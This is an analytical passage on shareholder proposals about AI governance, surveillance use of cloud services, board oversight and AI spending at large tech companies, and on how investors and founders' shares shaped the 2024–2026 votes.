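The filers made the same request again in 2026, with better evidence. *The Guardian* had reported that an Israeli military unit was storing mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated again, ended one contract with the unit, and in June 2026 published a summary that confirmed the storage. IPJC (2026), a Catholic justice organisation which posted the new proposal, stresses that a newspaper found the misuse after Microsoft's own checks had missed it.

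This is close to ideal evidence for a proposal about whether due diligence works, but it also points to a difficulty with the remedy. Microsoft says the newspaper relied on information the company could not access. A cloud provider that inspected its customers' files would breach their privacy and lose their business. An honest report might conclude that Microsoft can't detect much misuse once a contract is running, and that the useful checks are those it makes before signing.

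The 2026 filers together hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, up from $80 million in 2025. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) lists their objections to the June summary: it does not explain how Microsoft investigated, whether the military used the data to choose targets, or when the company will complete the improvements it promised. The filers also broaden the case beyond one conflict by mentioning US immigration authorities' use of Microsoft's cloud.

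Amazon left a comparable proposal off its 2026 ballot, so shareholders could not vote on it. The filers had asked the board to compare Amazon's sales of AI and cloud services with its own Responsible AI Approach and to explain any mismatch. PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence* gives the evidence, which centres on Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel, and on databases that Amazon hosts for US immigration enforcement. Such a request is hard to answer with existing publications, because companies rarely disclose where they have breached their own commitments.

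### One proposal in full: government use of Google's cloud

Alphabet is also a party to Project Nimbus. Zevin Asset Management, an American firm, filed the company's 2026 Proposal 11 on behalf of two clients, Denise and Gerald Bergman, with several co-filers. The filers and the board did not address each other's arguments.

The proposal asks Alphabet to assess the risks to its business from gaps in its controls over the data it handles for users and cloud customers. It also asks the company to evaluate how those gaps could lead its products to "facilitate surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting" when governments overreach, and to recommend ways to reduce the risk. Neither request mentions AI, but Google sells its AI models through the same cloud service, and the board relied partly on the company's AI policies in its reply.

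Zevin backed this with an example for each of four kinds of risk:

- for operations, a 2023 settlement over data that Google collected from people browsing in incognito mode
- for reputation, Project Nimbus
- for regulation, a €50 million fine from France's data protection authority
- for litigation, a 2025 jury award of $425 million over data that Google kept collecting after users had switched tracking off

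The two legal cases and the fine show that weak data controls cost money, but all three concern Google's own collection of data. Only Nimbus involves a government using Google's products on other people. Google's acceptable use policy forbids uses that can cause "death, serious harm, or injury", but Zevin argued, citing *The Guardian*, that the Nimbus contract limits Google's ability to restrict what the government does with the service. If this is accurate, Google has agreed not to fully enforce its policy against one customer.

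In a separate paper for shareholders, the faith-based investor coalition ICCR (2026) describes the request as "jurisdiction-agnostic". It says the central question is whether Alphabet keeps enough control to manage the risks when customers or governments use its technology in sensitive settings. This explanation is clearer than the proposal itself, which the proxy statement lists simply as "Report on Data Privacy".

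The board called the report duplicative. The table sets its main answers against the parts of the request.

| What the filers wanted assessed | What the board pointed to | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in data controls | Privacy reviews, an annual risk assessment, outside security certificates | Partly: these describe the controls, not the gaps |
| Governments that demand data from Google | Figures for each country since 2010 on requests for user data | Largely |
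| Governments that are customers and use the cloud for surveillance or targeting | A risk council for Google Cloud; customers can assess their own data protection | No |
| Contracts that limit Google's power to stop misuse | Nothing specific; the reply does not mention Nimbus | No |
| Recommended improvements | A list of existing measures | No |

The board's best evidence is Google's transparency reports, but they cover a different problem from the one Nimbus raises. The reports count government requests for people's data, and Google can refuse improper requests. When the government is itself the customer, it already has the data and uses Google's computers to analyse it, so there is no request to count.

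The board also said that Google may not use cloud customers' data for its own purposes. This rule protects the customer from Google, but it does not protect a person whose phone calls the customer has recorded. Inviting customers to assess their own data protection also does little if the customer is causing the harm.

The proposal lets Alphabet omit proprietary information, which allows for the fair objection that the company can't publish the terms of a government contract. Alphabet could still report how many contracts depart from its acceptable use policy, who approves the exceptions, and whether it has ever suspended a government customer. Its existing reports contain nothing like that, so they do not meet the core of the request.

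Zevin's broad request made the board's job easier. Half the proposal was about privacy in general, so the board could write two pages about privacy programmes without addressing the awkward part. A shorter request about government customers, like those Microsoft's shareholders have received, would have been harder to avoid.

### Similar requests from political opponents

Progressive and conservative filers often make nearly identical requests. NLPC's clause on training data follows the structure of Arjuna's earlier clause on misinformation almost word for word. Both cover risks to "operations and finances" and to public welfare, then the company's response and how the company measures the effectiveness of that response.

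They even cite some of the same evidence. Zevin's and NLPC's proposals at the same Alphabet meeting both mention the incognito mode case. Both filers also fear government surveillance, though Zevin wrote about Israel's contract and NLPC about American intelligence agencies and American citizens. Vancity and the National Center for Public Policy Research each cited a lawsuit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who says Google's AI spread false claims about him. Vancity used it as an example of misinformation, and the National Center used it to illustrate the legal risk of political uniformity among Alphabet's leaders.

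The filers' aims conflict on misinformation. The 2025 bias proposal at Alphabet cited the previous year's request for a misinformation report as a sign that "the loudest voices are calling for more, not less, censorship". Alphabet could publish both reports without contradiction, but tightening its filters to block more false claims about vaccines would please the filers worried about misinformation and give the bias proposal's filers a new example of censorship.

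Investors seem to consider more than the filer's politics when they vote. Anima, an Italian asset manager, supported NLPC's 2025 proposal on training data at Alphabet and opposed the one on bias, saying that the first addressed shareholders' concerns more comprehensively. EdenTree, a British manager with roots in the Church of England, backed NLPC's request at Microsoft in 2024. Copyright and privacy worry investors of every political view, which may be why a conservative group's proposal won the highest vote in the table.

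## Proposals on board oversight and AI spending

Some shareholders have asked for changes to the board itself, because a company can publish a report on AI without its directors changing how they work. They usually seek these changes through a committee's charter, which sets out what the committee must oversee. In late 2026 one investor group turned instead to whether these companies' spending on AI is earning a return.

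### What a charter changes in practice

Large boards divide their work among small committees of directors, which report to the full board. If a committee's charter mentions AI, the directors on that committee have to deal with it and managers know whom to brief. Otherwise, the whole board is responsible for AI and has to fit it in among its other business.

Amazon assigns "responsible AI development and AI governance" to its nominating and corporate governance committee, which also covers sustainability, social responsibility and the supply chain, according to its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026). The committee met four times in 2025, so its meeting time for AI was limited to part of those four meetings. The audit committee met six times and already covered topics including tax, data privacy, lobbying and pending lawsuits.

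Changing a committee's charter doesn't change who sits on it. Amazon's nominating committee happens to include Andrew Ng, the founding lead of Google's deep-learning project, Google Brain. Audit committees tend to recruit for financial knowledge, and Amazon has designated three members of its audit committee as financial experts. Such directors know about internal controls and litigation, but they may struggle to judge whether a model's safety tests were adequate.

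Reporting lines become clearer, though managers still decide much of what goes into the reports. There can also be gaps between committees. Another Amazon committee oversees workplace safety and discrimination, so software that schedules or dismisses warehouse workers could fall under either committee.

The effect on legal exposure is harder to predict. Under Delaware law, directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks. A charter helps them show that they had a monitoring system, but it also makes it easier for a plaintiff to identify whom to blame. In November 2026 an Alphabet shareholder, Phil Rosen, sued 13 directors and executives on the company's behalf over the data used to train its AI. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the complaint singles out the audit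 committee for its "heightened responsibilities to identify, assess, and mitigate risks".

No court has tested Rosen's allegations. Other shareholders say the audit committee's charter was unclear on AI, but Rosen sued anyway, so leaving AI out of a charter doesn't seem to protect directors from lawsuits. The suit also asks the court to order changes to how the board oversees copyright and biometric privacy. Such an order would bind Alphabet, which a shareholder vote can't do.

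### Alphabet in 2024: the AI Principles

Trillium asked Alphabet for reports on its algorithms in 2022 and 2023, then escalated by proposing a charter amendment in 2024, according to *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals* (Cave, O'Brien and Hearon, 2024). The amendment, set out in Trillium's *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024), would make the audit and compliance committee responsible for overseeing Alphabet's AI activities and for "ensuring management's comprehensive and complete implementation of its AI Principles". Those principles, which Alphabet adopted in 2018, included being socially beneficial and testing for safety.

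Trillium's evidence was mostly press coverage of Google rushing its AI work. *The New York Times* had reported on a project to build AI tools that give users life advice, and a commentator had called the launch of a feature connecting Google's chatbot to users' email "a mess". Neither story shows that the directors failed to discuss these products. Trillium also made a version of the universal owner argument, that diversified shareholders may lose money if Alphabet's AI harms their other investments.

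Alphabet's board recommended voting against Trillium's proposal. Cave and colleagues found that boards facing AI proposals that year generally cited their existing policies and disclosures and the risk of revealing strategy. That risk hardly applies to a charter, which reveals nothing about products. A better objection is that Trillium wanted directors to ensure "complete" implementation of principles as vague as "be socially beneficial", and it is hard to see how any committee could certify that. The proposal got 7.4% of the vote.

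### Amazon in 2025: an outside review

In 2024, the union federation AFL-CIO asked Amazon to create a board committee on the human rights risks of AI, and the proposal received 9.7% of the vote. A milder proposal in 2025 asked Amazon to publish on its website an independent assessment of how well the board and its committees were set up to oversee those risks, according to PRI's *Assessment of board structure for oversight of AI at AMAZON.COM, INC*. ICCR's *Amazon 2025 shareholder proposals* (2025) identifies the AFL-CIO as the filer of the 2025 proposal.

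The supporting argument cited a recruitment tool that Amazon reportedly scrapped in 2018 because it had learned to favour men. It also cited a contract to analyse military drone footage, which Amazon reportedly took over after Google employees protested against it. The recruitment case could count for or against the proposal, since somebody at Amazon noticed the problem and stopped the project.

Amazon's board opposed every shareholder proposal that year, as it had in earlier years, arguing that existing policies, disclosures and progress made them unnecessary (summarised in GeekWire, 2025). Like Alphabet's reply to Vancity, the board's response did not provide the outside view the filer wanted.

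The asset manager Anima, which supported the proposal, thought an outside assessment would help Amazon and its investors judge whether the company's policies worked. PRI's *Human Rights Impact of AI Deployment at AMAZON.COM, INC* records 10.27% support for the proposal, barely more than the committee proposal had received.

### Alphabet in 2026: the audit committee's charter

SHARE returned to Alphabet's charter in 2026, together with the American asset manager Parnassus and PFA, a Danish pension company. PFA's involvement matters because asset owners seldom put their names to AI proposals themselves. The filers wanted the audit committee to have formal oversight of responsible AI development and deployment, and of AI risks to the human rights of users and others. PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* lists what the committee would review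 and discuss with the full board:

- significant matters in Alphabet's AI strategies, policies and initiatives
- public policy and regulatory risks
- how Alphabet carries out its own AI policies

This version was easier to accept than Trillium's because "reviewing and discussing" does not require directors to guarantee the result. The filers also had a new argument because Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from the committee's remit in October 2025.

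SHARE (2026) called formal board oversight a baseline requirement for a company of Alphabet's size and named Microsoft, Meta, Cisco and others that had already assigned it to a committee. It also cited a $68 million settlement over claims that Google Assistant recorded private conversations, and settlements by Alphabet and the chatbot company Character.AI over alleged harm to minors. These settlements show that AI products can be expensive to defend, but not that adding oversight to a charter would have prevented the harm.

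The proposal got 3.7% of the vote, half of Trillium's result. The founders held 52.9% of the votes, but even if they voted every share against it, only about 8% of the other votes supported it.

### Amazon in 2026: a workers' council

The most ambitious of these requests came from Amazon's warehouse workers. Their proposal, published by the retail workers' campaign group United for Respect (2026), called for an independent advisory council to provide "formal oversight, review, and recommendations" on AI and robotics across Amazon's operations. Hourly and frontline workers would make up most of the council, alongside worker advocates and experts in civil rights, labour standards, safety and technology ethics. Its remit would include the systems Amazon uses to hire, schedule, discipline and dismiss people.

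Part of the argument is that workers may know things directors don't. The text describes opaque systems for monitoring productivity and making disciplinary decisions, and warehouse staff would be well placed to notice when one goes wrong. The financial case is weaker. The text cites the risk of fines of up to 7% of global turnover under the EU's AI Act, but that rate applies only to practices the Act bans. The text also treats a 5.6% fall in Amazon's share price as a sign of concern about "AI-driven restructuring", although Amazon had just announced $200 billion of capital spending, which could explain the fall equally well.

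Glass Lewis reports that the proposal received 0.001% of the vote, though this is not Amazon's official count. Such a low figure is plausible because Amazon's proxy card has boxes for four shareholder proposals, and the council proposal is not one of them. Barchart's *Amazon.com shareholders back board as Jassy touts AI, AWS growth* reports that Joan Morris, who works at an Amazon warehouse in Georgia, presented the proposal from the floor. Amazon recommended a vote against it.

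Shareholders who returned the proxy card authorized three Amazon executives, including the chief executive, Andy Jassy, to vote for them on anything not listed, so supporting the council probably meant attending the online meeting and voting there. At a company worth $2.8 trillion, 0.001% is about $28 million of shares, roughly what a few dozen committed people and one or two small funds might hold. The result is therefore almost no evidence of what investors thought of the idea.

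### Why investors rejected these requests

Based on both 2026 results, Glass Lewis thinks investors increasingly expect directors to oversee AI but are reluctant to override a board "unless the proponent has identified a clear problem" and offered a sensible solution. It adds that shareholders may worry that new risks will overload audit committees and possibly cause more accounting errors. For the reasons above, the explanation can't be right for the council, but it deserves more attention in Alphabet's case.

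Cave and colleagues similarly concluded in 2024 that most investors find changes to directors' responsibilities "overly prescriptive", and the votes give this some support.

| Request | Company and year | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Report on AI use and ethical guidelines | Netflix, 2024 | 43.3% |
| Report on AI use and ethical guidelines | Apple, 2024 | 37.5% |
| One vote for every share | Alphabet, 2026 | 31.2% |
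| Outside review of board oversight of AI | Amazon, 2025 | 10.3% |
| New board committee on AI and human rights | Amazon, 2024 | 9.7% |
| AI in the audit committee's charter | Alphabet, 2024 and 2026 | 7.4%, then 3.7% |

Two rows, however, fit this pattern poorly. Ending Alphabet's dual-class shares would change the company far more than a paragraph in a charter would, yet that proposal got over eight times the support of SHARE's. The proposal for an outside review did not prescribe how the board should organise itself, yet it got barely more support than the proposal for a new committee.

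A more likely explanation is that investors support structural changes once they have a settled view on them. Many have had policies on equal voting rights and independent chairs for years and can apply them easily. Glass Lewis (2025) recommended voting for an independent chair at Amazon and against the AI review on the same ballot. Few investors have a comparable policy on which committee should oversee AI, so they leave that decision to the directors.

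The filers argue that formal oversight is already the norm. Rasmus Bessing of PFA said that since Alphabet's peers had formalised oversight, "investors expect the same of Alphabet". Juana Lee of SHARE argued that without a clear mandate, accountability is spread across the whole board, which can mean in practice that nobody is accountable. Calling the proposal "prescriptive" also seems harsh, because it left the board free to decide the content of its AI policies.

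The comparison with peers is only moderately persuasive. Meta, one of those peers, has made a committee responsible for overseeing AI, yet it still ignored the investors in the Collective Impact Coalition. But the demand for "a clear problem" is hard for filers to meet, because proof that a board neglects AI would be in its agendas and minutes, which shareholders don't normally see. The review proposed by the AFL-CIO might have supplied some of that proof, but investors voted it down too.

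Support for social proposals has fallen in general, which probably accounts for part of the drop at Alphabet between 2024 and 2026. At Amazon, support for a proposal on warehouse working conditions fell from 44% in 2022 to 22% in 2025. Nobody has published evidence that would separate the effect of this general decline from shareholders' dislike of what the Alphabet proposal asked for.

### Proposals on the return on AI investment

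At the end of November 2026, SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* listed new proposals for the 2027 meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. All four are requests for reports on the return on AI investment.

In its proposal, SOC Investment Group (2026) asks Amazon's board to report the company's return on AI data centres, its own AI models and its stakes in AI developers. The report would also state how much future revenue Amazon needs to match its performance over the past ten years. The revenue figure is the more useful disclosure, because it would give shareholders a target to check results against.

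The evidence is about cash, starting with Amazon's capital spending, which was $4.6 billion in 2015 and will be around $220 billion in 2026. Free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for equipment and buildings, fell from $38 billion in 2024 to $11 billion in 2025 and was minus $42 billion over the twelve months to September 2026. Amazon also has $267 billion of commitments that don't appear on its balance sheet. Its shares fell 7% after third-quarter results showed spending nearly $19 billion above analysts' estimates.

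Jassy told Amazon's 2026 meeting that AI revenue in the cloud business had passed an annual rate of $15 billion in the first quarter, so SOC overstates its case when it says none of the four companies has disclosed what its AI products earn. According to SOC, Amazon has not disclosed how much AI revenue would be enough.

A rough calculation with invented assumptions shows why that matters. Suppose Amazon spends $200 billion on AI data centres that last five years on average, and wants a 15% return each year. It would need at least $70 billion in annual revenue, with $40 billion covering wear on the equipment and $30 billion as profit, plus enough to pay for electricity and staff. If the equipment lasts ten years instead, the $70 billion drops to $50 billion. Shareholders have to guess at the real figures, which Amazon knows.

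The request is no longer focused on harm. Amazon could answer it in full without mentioning surveillance, discrimination or model safety, and a product that hurts people can still earn an excellent return. The request could indirectly improve or worsen safety, because investors who see poor returns may push a company to build less or to release products sooner.

SOC's proposals may do better than the ones on charters because they ask for financial information and leave every decision to the directors. Concern about AI spending also crosses political lines. At Amazon's 2026 meeting, the conservative NLPC cited rising AI spending when it asked for a report on the cost of the company's climate commitments. The board called that report "impractical, potentially misleading, and not meaningful to shareholders". It could object to SOC's proposals on much the same grounds, because many data centres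 serve both AI and ordinary cloud customers.

Amazon might also try to exclude the proposal as ordinary business, since it concerns how the company invests its capital. SOC or the shareholder it represents would then have to sue or present the request from the floor, as Morris did.

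## How the votes are counted and who casts them

In the most recent votes on proposals about how companies source AI training data, 13.4% of the votes at Microsoft and 12.3% at Alphabet were in favour. The two totals are not directly comparable because Alphabet's founders control most of the votes at its meetings. Nearly a third of the votes cast by Alphabet's other shareholders were in favour.

### Taking out the founders' votes

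Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own shares that carry ten votes each, and so does Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. According to Glass Lewis, the founders held 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta in 2026, with less than 20% of either company's economic value. Neither company publishes results by share class, so outsiders have to estimate how independent shareholders voted. The usual method assumes that founders vote all their shares and vote against the proposal:

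*independent support = votes in favour ÷ (votes cast − founders' votes)*

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) reports the vote on the training-data proposal. Shareholders cast 12.37 billion of the 14.18 billion possible votes, with 1.51 billion in favour. The founders hold 52.9% of all possible votes, or 7.50 billion. Subtracting these from the votes cast leaves 4.87 billion from everyone else, and the votes in favour equal 31% of that.

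The table repeats the calculation for other proposals at the same meeting. The last column excludes all ten-vote shares, even those the founders don't own.

| Alphabet, 2026 | Total support | Without the founders | Without any ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 31.1% | 79.0% | 95.9% |
| Training data | 12.2% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| AI misinformation | 9.3% | 23.5% | 28.6% |
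| Climate targets and AI's energy use | 7.3% | 18.6% | 22.6% |
| Data privacy (Proposal 11) | 6.0% | 15.3% | 18.5% |
| AI in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 9.5% | 11.5% |

It is fairly safe to assume that the founders voted against these proposals, because both sit on the board, which opposed them all. If they left some shares unvoted, independent support would be lower than estimated. No plausible correction would change an outcome, because the founders' shares were about 61% of the votes cast, enough to defeat a proposal even if every other shareholder had supported it.

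For Meta, the estimate of independent support also depends on turnout. The training-data proposal got 10.2% of the votes cast there in 2026. Zuckerberg holds 60.8% of all votes, so if 88% were cast, other shareholders cast 27.2%, and independent support would be 33%. It would be 36% if turnout were 85%, and 31% if turnout were 91%.

A turnout of about 88% seems reasonable because it roughly reproduces an earlier estimate by the research firm Morningstar. Stewart and Meng (2025), in *Investor Views on AI Oversight*, calculated support among independent shareholders for 15 AI proposals at American companies between December 2023 and February 2025. Only one, a 2024 proposal on AI misinformation at Meta, won a majority of independent votes. It got 54% of those votes but 17% of all votes, and Zuckerberg's votes defeated it.

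### Why published estimates differ

Estimates of independent support depend most on whose votes are removed. For the training data proposal at Alphabet, removing only Page's and Brin's votes gives 31% support, while removing every ten-vote share gives 38%. The second method assumes that all other holders of these shares also sided with the board. It puts independent support for equal voting rights at 96%, which is suspiciously high, so some of those holders may have voted in favour. Stewart and Meng remove the votes of founders, executives, directors and strategic investors.

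Estimates also differ in what they count as a vote. Alphabet's reported turnout of 91.3% includes 580 million "broker non-votes", which are shares held through a broker whose owners gave no voting instructions. The broker can vote these shares on routine matters, such as the choice of auditor, but not on shareholder proposals. Combining the 91.3% turnout with the 12.3% result gives 29% independent support instead of 31%, because the calculation counts the non-votes as votes cast.

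Abstentions have a smaller effect. Alphabet includes them in the total, which gives 12.2% for training data, and Glass Lewis' 12.3% leaves them out.

Publishing the results by share class would resolve most of this uncertainty. Meta shareholders voted in 2026 on a proposal for this disclosure, and Glass Lewis reports that the proposal came close to majority support.

### How founders' votes keep proposals off later ballots

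The table shows how much support a filer needs from independent shareholders to reach the thresholds for resubmitting a proposal on the same subject. The figures are based on Alphabet's 2026 turnout and an assumed turnout of 88% at Meta.

| Votes on the subject in five years | Total support required | Independent support needed at Alphabet | Independent support needed at Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 13% | 16% |
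| Two | 15% | 38% | 49% |
| Three or more | 25% | 64% | 81% |

SHARE's proposal on the audit committee's charter got 3.7% of all votes, below even the lowest resubmission threshold, so Alphabet can exclude the subject until 2030. But about 9.5% of independent votes supported it, which at a company with one vote per share would be enough to bring back a subject after a first vote. Even then, SHARE's proposal might have fallen short, because Alphabet could argue that Trillium's 2024 charter proposal was the first vote on the same subject, which would raise the threshold to 15%.

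The effect is clearer for the training-data proposal. Support of 31% among independent shareholders would pass all three thresholds, but total support of 12.3% was too low for a proposal that had been voted on twice. The founders' votes therefore defeat the proposal and let the company keep it off the ballot for three years.

### One vote per share at Microsoft

Microsoft's results need no such adjustment because each share has one vote and the company counts only votes for and against. The 2025 proposal on training data received 684 million votes for and 4.44 billion against, or 13.4% support.

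Microsoft's published percentages are best compared with the independent estimates for Alphabet and Meta. By that measure, the training-data proposal got more than twice as much support at Alphabet as at Microsoft. Its support at Alphabet was also slightly higher than that for the 2025 human rights proposals at Microsoft, which got 26.3% and 27.5% and attracted much more attention. If founders had controlled Microsoft to the same extent as Alphabet, the published result for the proposal that got 26.3% would have been about 10%.

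Amazon is much closer to Microsoft in this respect. Stewart and Meng's adjustment raised the 2024 vote for an AI committee at Amazon only from 10% to 11%.

### Average support has fallen since 2024

According to Glass Lewis, average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta was 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. These figures include the founders' votes, but the founders' control changed too little to explain a fall this large.

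Part of the fall comes from changes in which proposals Glass Lewis counted. Stewart and Meng list six AI proposals at the three companies in 2024, with average support of only 14%. Glass Lewis includes proposals "indirectly related" to AI, so it presumably also counted some that were more popular. In 2026 the proposal for a workers' council at Amazon received 0.001% support, which lowered the average by nearly a percentage point.

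Comparing similar proposals over time avoids most of this problem.

| Proposal | Earlier vote | Later vote |
|---|---|---|
| AI misinformation, Alphabet | 18% (2024) | 9.3% (2026) |
| AI in the audit committee's charter, Alphabet | 7.4% (2024) | 3.7% (2026) |
| Climate targets and AI's energy use, Amazon | 20.1% (2025) | 18.4% (2026) |
| Training data, Alphabet | 12.4% (2025) | 12.3% (2026) |
| Training data, Meta | 9.9% (2025) | 10.2% (2026) |

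Support for the requests from 2024 had halved by 2026, although their wording also changed. Support for those from 2025 barely changed. This suggests that most of the real decline happened between the 2024 and 2025 meetings, and that the further drop in 2026 came mainly from a less popular set of proposals.

Investor support for shareholder proposals in general rose in 2026. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that it averaged 27.9%, the highest in recent years, based on data from Broadridge, a company that processes proxy votes. Proposals on corporate governance probably account for much of that figure. *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (Cooley, 2026) reports average support of 34% for governance proposals, compared with 15% for social proposals.

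### The largest asset managers

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three big index fund managers, can't explain much of the fall in support for AI proposals after 2024. They have become more reluctant to support environmental and social proposals, but they gave AI proposals little support to begin with. Of Stewart and Meng's 15 proposals, BlackRock backed one, the 2024 request for a human rights assessment of Alphabet's AI-driven advertising. Vanguard and State Street backed none, though State Street abstained on the training data proposal at Microsoft. Their opposition does help explain why AI proposals lose.

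BlackRock usually said the company already had adequate policies or disclosure. For the one proposal it supported, it acknowledged Alphabet's efforts and said a vote in favour might speed up progress. Stewart and Meng found no manager that had opposed a proposal because it thought AI immaterial.

Other managers were much more favourable, especially in Europe. On average, the 20 American managers in the study supported 30% of the AI proposals they voted on, and the 15 European ones supported 77%. Allianz Global Investors, Amundi, Candriam and Nordea supported every one. These averages give a small manager the same weight as BlackRock, so they reflect how managers' opinions vary more than how voting power is distributed.

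Political pressure is a plausible reason for some of the American reluctance. Republican politicians have accused large managers of using clients' money to pursue political goals, and voting against a contested proposal is an easy way to avoid that charge. The evidence that this pressure affected votes on AI in particular is weak. Among proposals that at least 30% of independent shareholders supported, the American managers backed 41% of those on AI and 35% of environmental and social ones generally. If political pressure was the main cause, it seems to have affected AI less than other subjects.

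### Proxy advisers

Most large investors vote at thousands of meetings a year and can't study every proposal, so many rely at least partly on a proxy adviser. Cooley found that social proposals in 2026 averaged 34% support when ISS, a proxy adviser, recommended them and 10% when it opposed them. For environmental proposals, the averages were 33% and 14%.

Cooley notes that this is a correlation. ISS may change investors' minds, or it may recommend proposals that investors would have supported anyway. But some managers' published reasons suggest direct influence. Allianz Global Investors, Candriam and Principal explained several of their AI votes in exactly the same words, which they probably took from an adviser.

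A change in an adviser's recommendation could also explain why support for the training-data proposal at Microsoft fell from 36% in December 2024 to 13% a year later. A nearly identical proposal got only 12% at Apple in February 2025, eleven weeks after the 2024 Microsoft vote, and opinion rarely shifts that far so quickly. BlackRock and Vanguard opposed the proposal at both companies, so other investors must account for the difference. Invesco, Principal and Fidelity International all supported it at Microsoft and then opposed it at Apple.

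The fall at Microsoft is about the size of the gap that Cooley associates with ISS's support, which is consistent with a changed recommendation but doesn't prove one. Donald Trump also returned to office between the Microsoft and Apple meetings, and some investors may have thought that Microsoft, which *The New York Times* was suing over training data, had more to explain than Apple did.

### How Norway's fund voted

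Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) publishes both its expectations of companies and its votes, so it is an unusually good case for testing whether the two match. It backed nine of the 15 proposals in Stewart and Meng's study, far more than the American index managers did, but it was still among the three least supportive European investors studied. The table groups its votes at the four companies by subject.

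| Subject | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| AI misinformation | Microsoft 2023 and 2024; Alphabet 2024 and 2026; Meta 2024 | None |
| AI-driven advertising | Alphabet 2024; Meta 2024 | None |
| Data protection in AI chatbots | Meta 2026 | None |
| Human rights, privacy and customers' conduct | Microsoft 2023, 2024 and 2025 (countries with poor records); Meta 2026; Alphabet 2026 (Proposal 11) | Microsoft 2025 (due diligence on misuse) |
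| Board oversight of AI | None | Alphabet 2024 and 2026; Amazon 2024 and 2025 |
| Training data | None | Microsoft 2024 and 2025; Amazon 2025; Alphabet 2026; Meta 2026 |
| Climate, energy and water | None | Microsoft 2024 and 2025 (oil and gas); Amazon 2025 and 2026; Alphabet 2026 (two proposals); Meta 2026 |

Stewart and Meng's table lists NBIM as voting for the 2024 proposal on advertising at Alphabet, but they also quote NBIM's reason for voting against. The quotation is probably in the wrong place, because several other investors' comments beside it are about the audit committee's charter, a separate proposal that NBIM did oppose.

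Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) names large-scale misinformation as a danger to society in its view on responsible AI, and its support for reports on misinformation follows directly from that. It backed the first of these proposals at Microsoft in December 2023, four months after publishing the view. It supported the next one there a year later (Norges Bank Investment Management), when some other European managers thought Microsoft's reporting had become good enough. The 2026 proposal at Alphabet was for an outside assessment, which also fits the view's call for independent verification. In line with the view, which includes privacy among its safeguards, NBIM voted in May 2026 for a data protection assessment of Meta's AI chatbots.

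### Proposal 11 and the split votes on human rights

In June 2026 NBIM announced that it would support Alphabet's Proposal 11, on the risks of gaps in the company's data controls, including when governments use its cloud. *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the announcement gave the campaign momentum. More than 40 investors with $1.15 trillion under management already supported the proposal. But they directly held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of the company, so support from a large shareholder outside the group was valuable.

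The proposal still got only 6% of all votes and about 15% of independent ones. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) may have announced its vote too late to persuade many others. According to its *Vår stemmegivning*, NBIM publishes its votes five days before each meeting. Many investors have probably decided by then.

Six months earlier, NBIM had opposed a fairly similar proposal at Microsoft, which asked how well the company's due diligence detects customers' misuse of its technology. At the same meeting, it supported a proposal for a report on operating in countries with serious human rights problems. News coverage of the two votes seemed contradictory but was correct, because the articles were about different proposals. Skjeseth (2025), in *Norway*, relayed a report that the fund was backing Microsoft in a human rights vote, while Adomaitis, in *Norway wealth fund to vote for human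 rights report at Microsoft AGM*, reported that it would vote against management.

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) opposed the due diligence proposal at Microsoft, saying the company did not appear to have "significant gaps" in managing or reporting the risk. Microsoft had described improvements to its due diligence a month before the vote, whereas Alphabet's board had said nothing specific about the company's contract with Israel. That may be why NBIM treated the two companies differently, but it explains many of its votes with the same standard paragraphs, so its published reasons don't show what it thought was missing at Alphabet or sufficient at Microsoft.

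Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) was more critical of Palantir, an American data analysis company that works for armed forces. In 2026 it supported both human rights proposals there, one of them on due diligence. A Catholic congregation that filed a proposal at Palantir says 56% of non-insider investors voted for a human rights impact assessment, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice. Investors, including NBIM, may therefore be more willing to challenge a company whose main customers include governments than one that sells to everybody.

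### Where the votes and the view disagree

Norges Bank Investment Management's (NBIM's) votes on board oversight are the hardest to reconcile with its stated view on AI. That view starts with the board's accountability for AI, yet NBIM opposed all four requests to strengthen or examine that accountability. At Amazon in 2025, it again found no significant gaps. This is defensible, since Amazon has made a board committee responsible for AI and NBIM's view does not require a particular structure.

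Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) gave the same reason at Alphabet in 2026, where that reason is less convincing. The board's answer to the charter proposal relied partly on its Risk and Compliance Committee, which was created in October 2025 and met once that year. Although NBIM could reasonably have waited to see how the committee performed, a fund that tells boards to take responsibility for AI might have been expected to support a request that one committee's charter mention AI, especially as the change would have taken almost no effort.

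The view also asks companies to explain how they trained their systems, but NBIM opposed all five proposals on training data at the four companies. NBIM again said it saw no significant gaps, although Alphabet, for one, publishes no figures on how much of its training data it has licensed. NBIM may also have thought the requests poorly targeted, because much of the supporting evidence was about advertising and other uses of personal data.

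Norges Bank Investment Management's (NBIM's) climate votes don't contradict its view on AI, in which it does not ask companies to limit their energy use, but they are harder to reconcile with its separate expectations on climate change. In 2026 NBIM saw no significant gaps at Amazon. It also saw none at Alphabet, whose emissions had risen by half even though its target was to halve them.

NBIM's votes therefore match its view on AI on proposals that ask for information about harm to users or the public from misinformation or weak privacy, but not well on how boards supervise AI or how companies train their models. One reason may be that NBIM votes under its general guidelines, and none of the published explanations for its votes at these meetings cites its view on AI. The guidelines also rule out proposals that prescribe strategy or detailed methods, which favours requests for reports.

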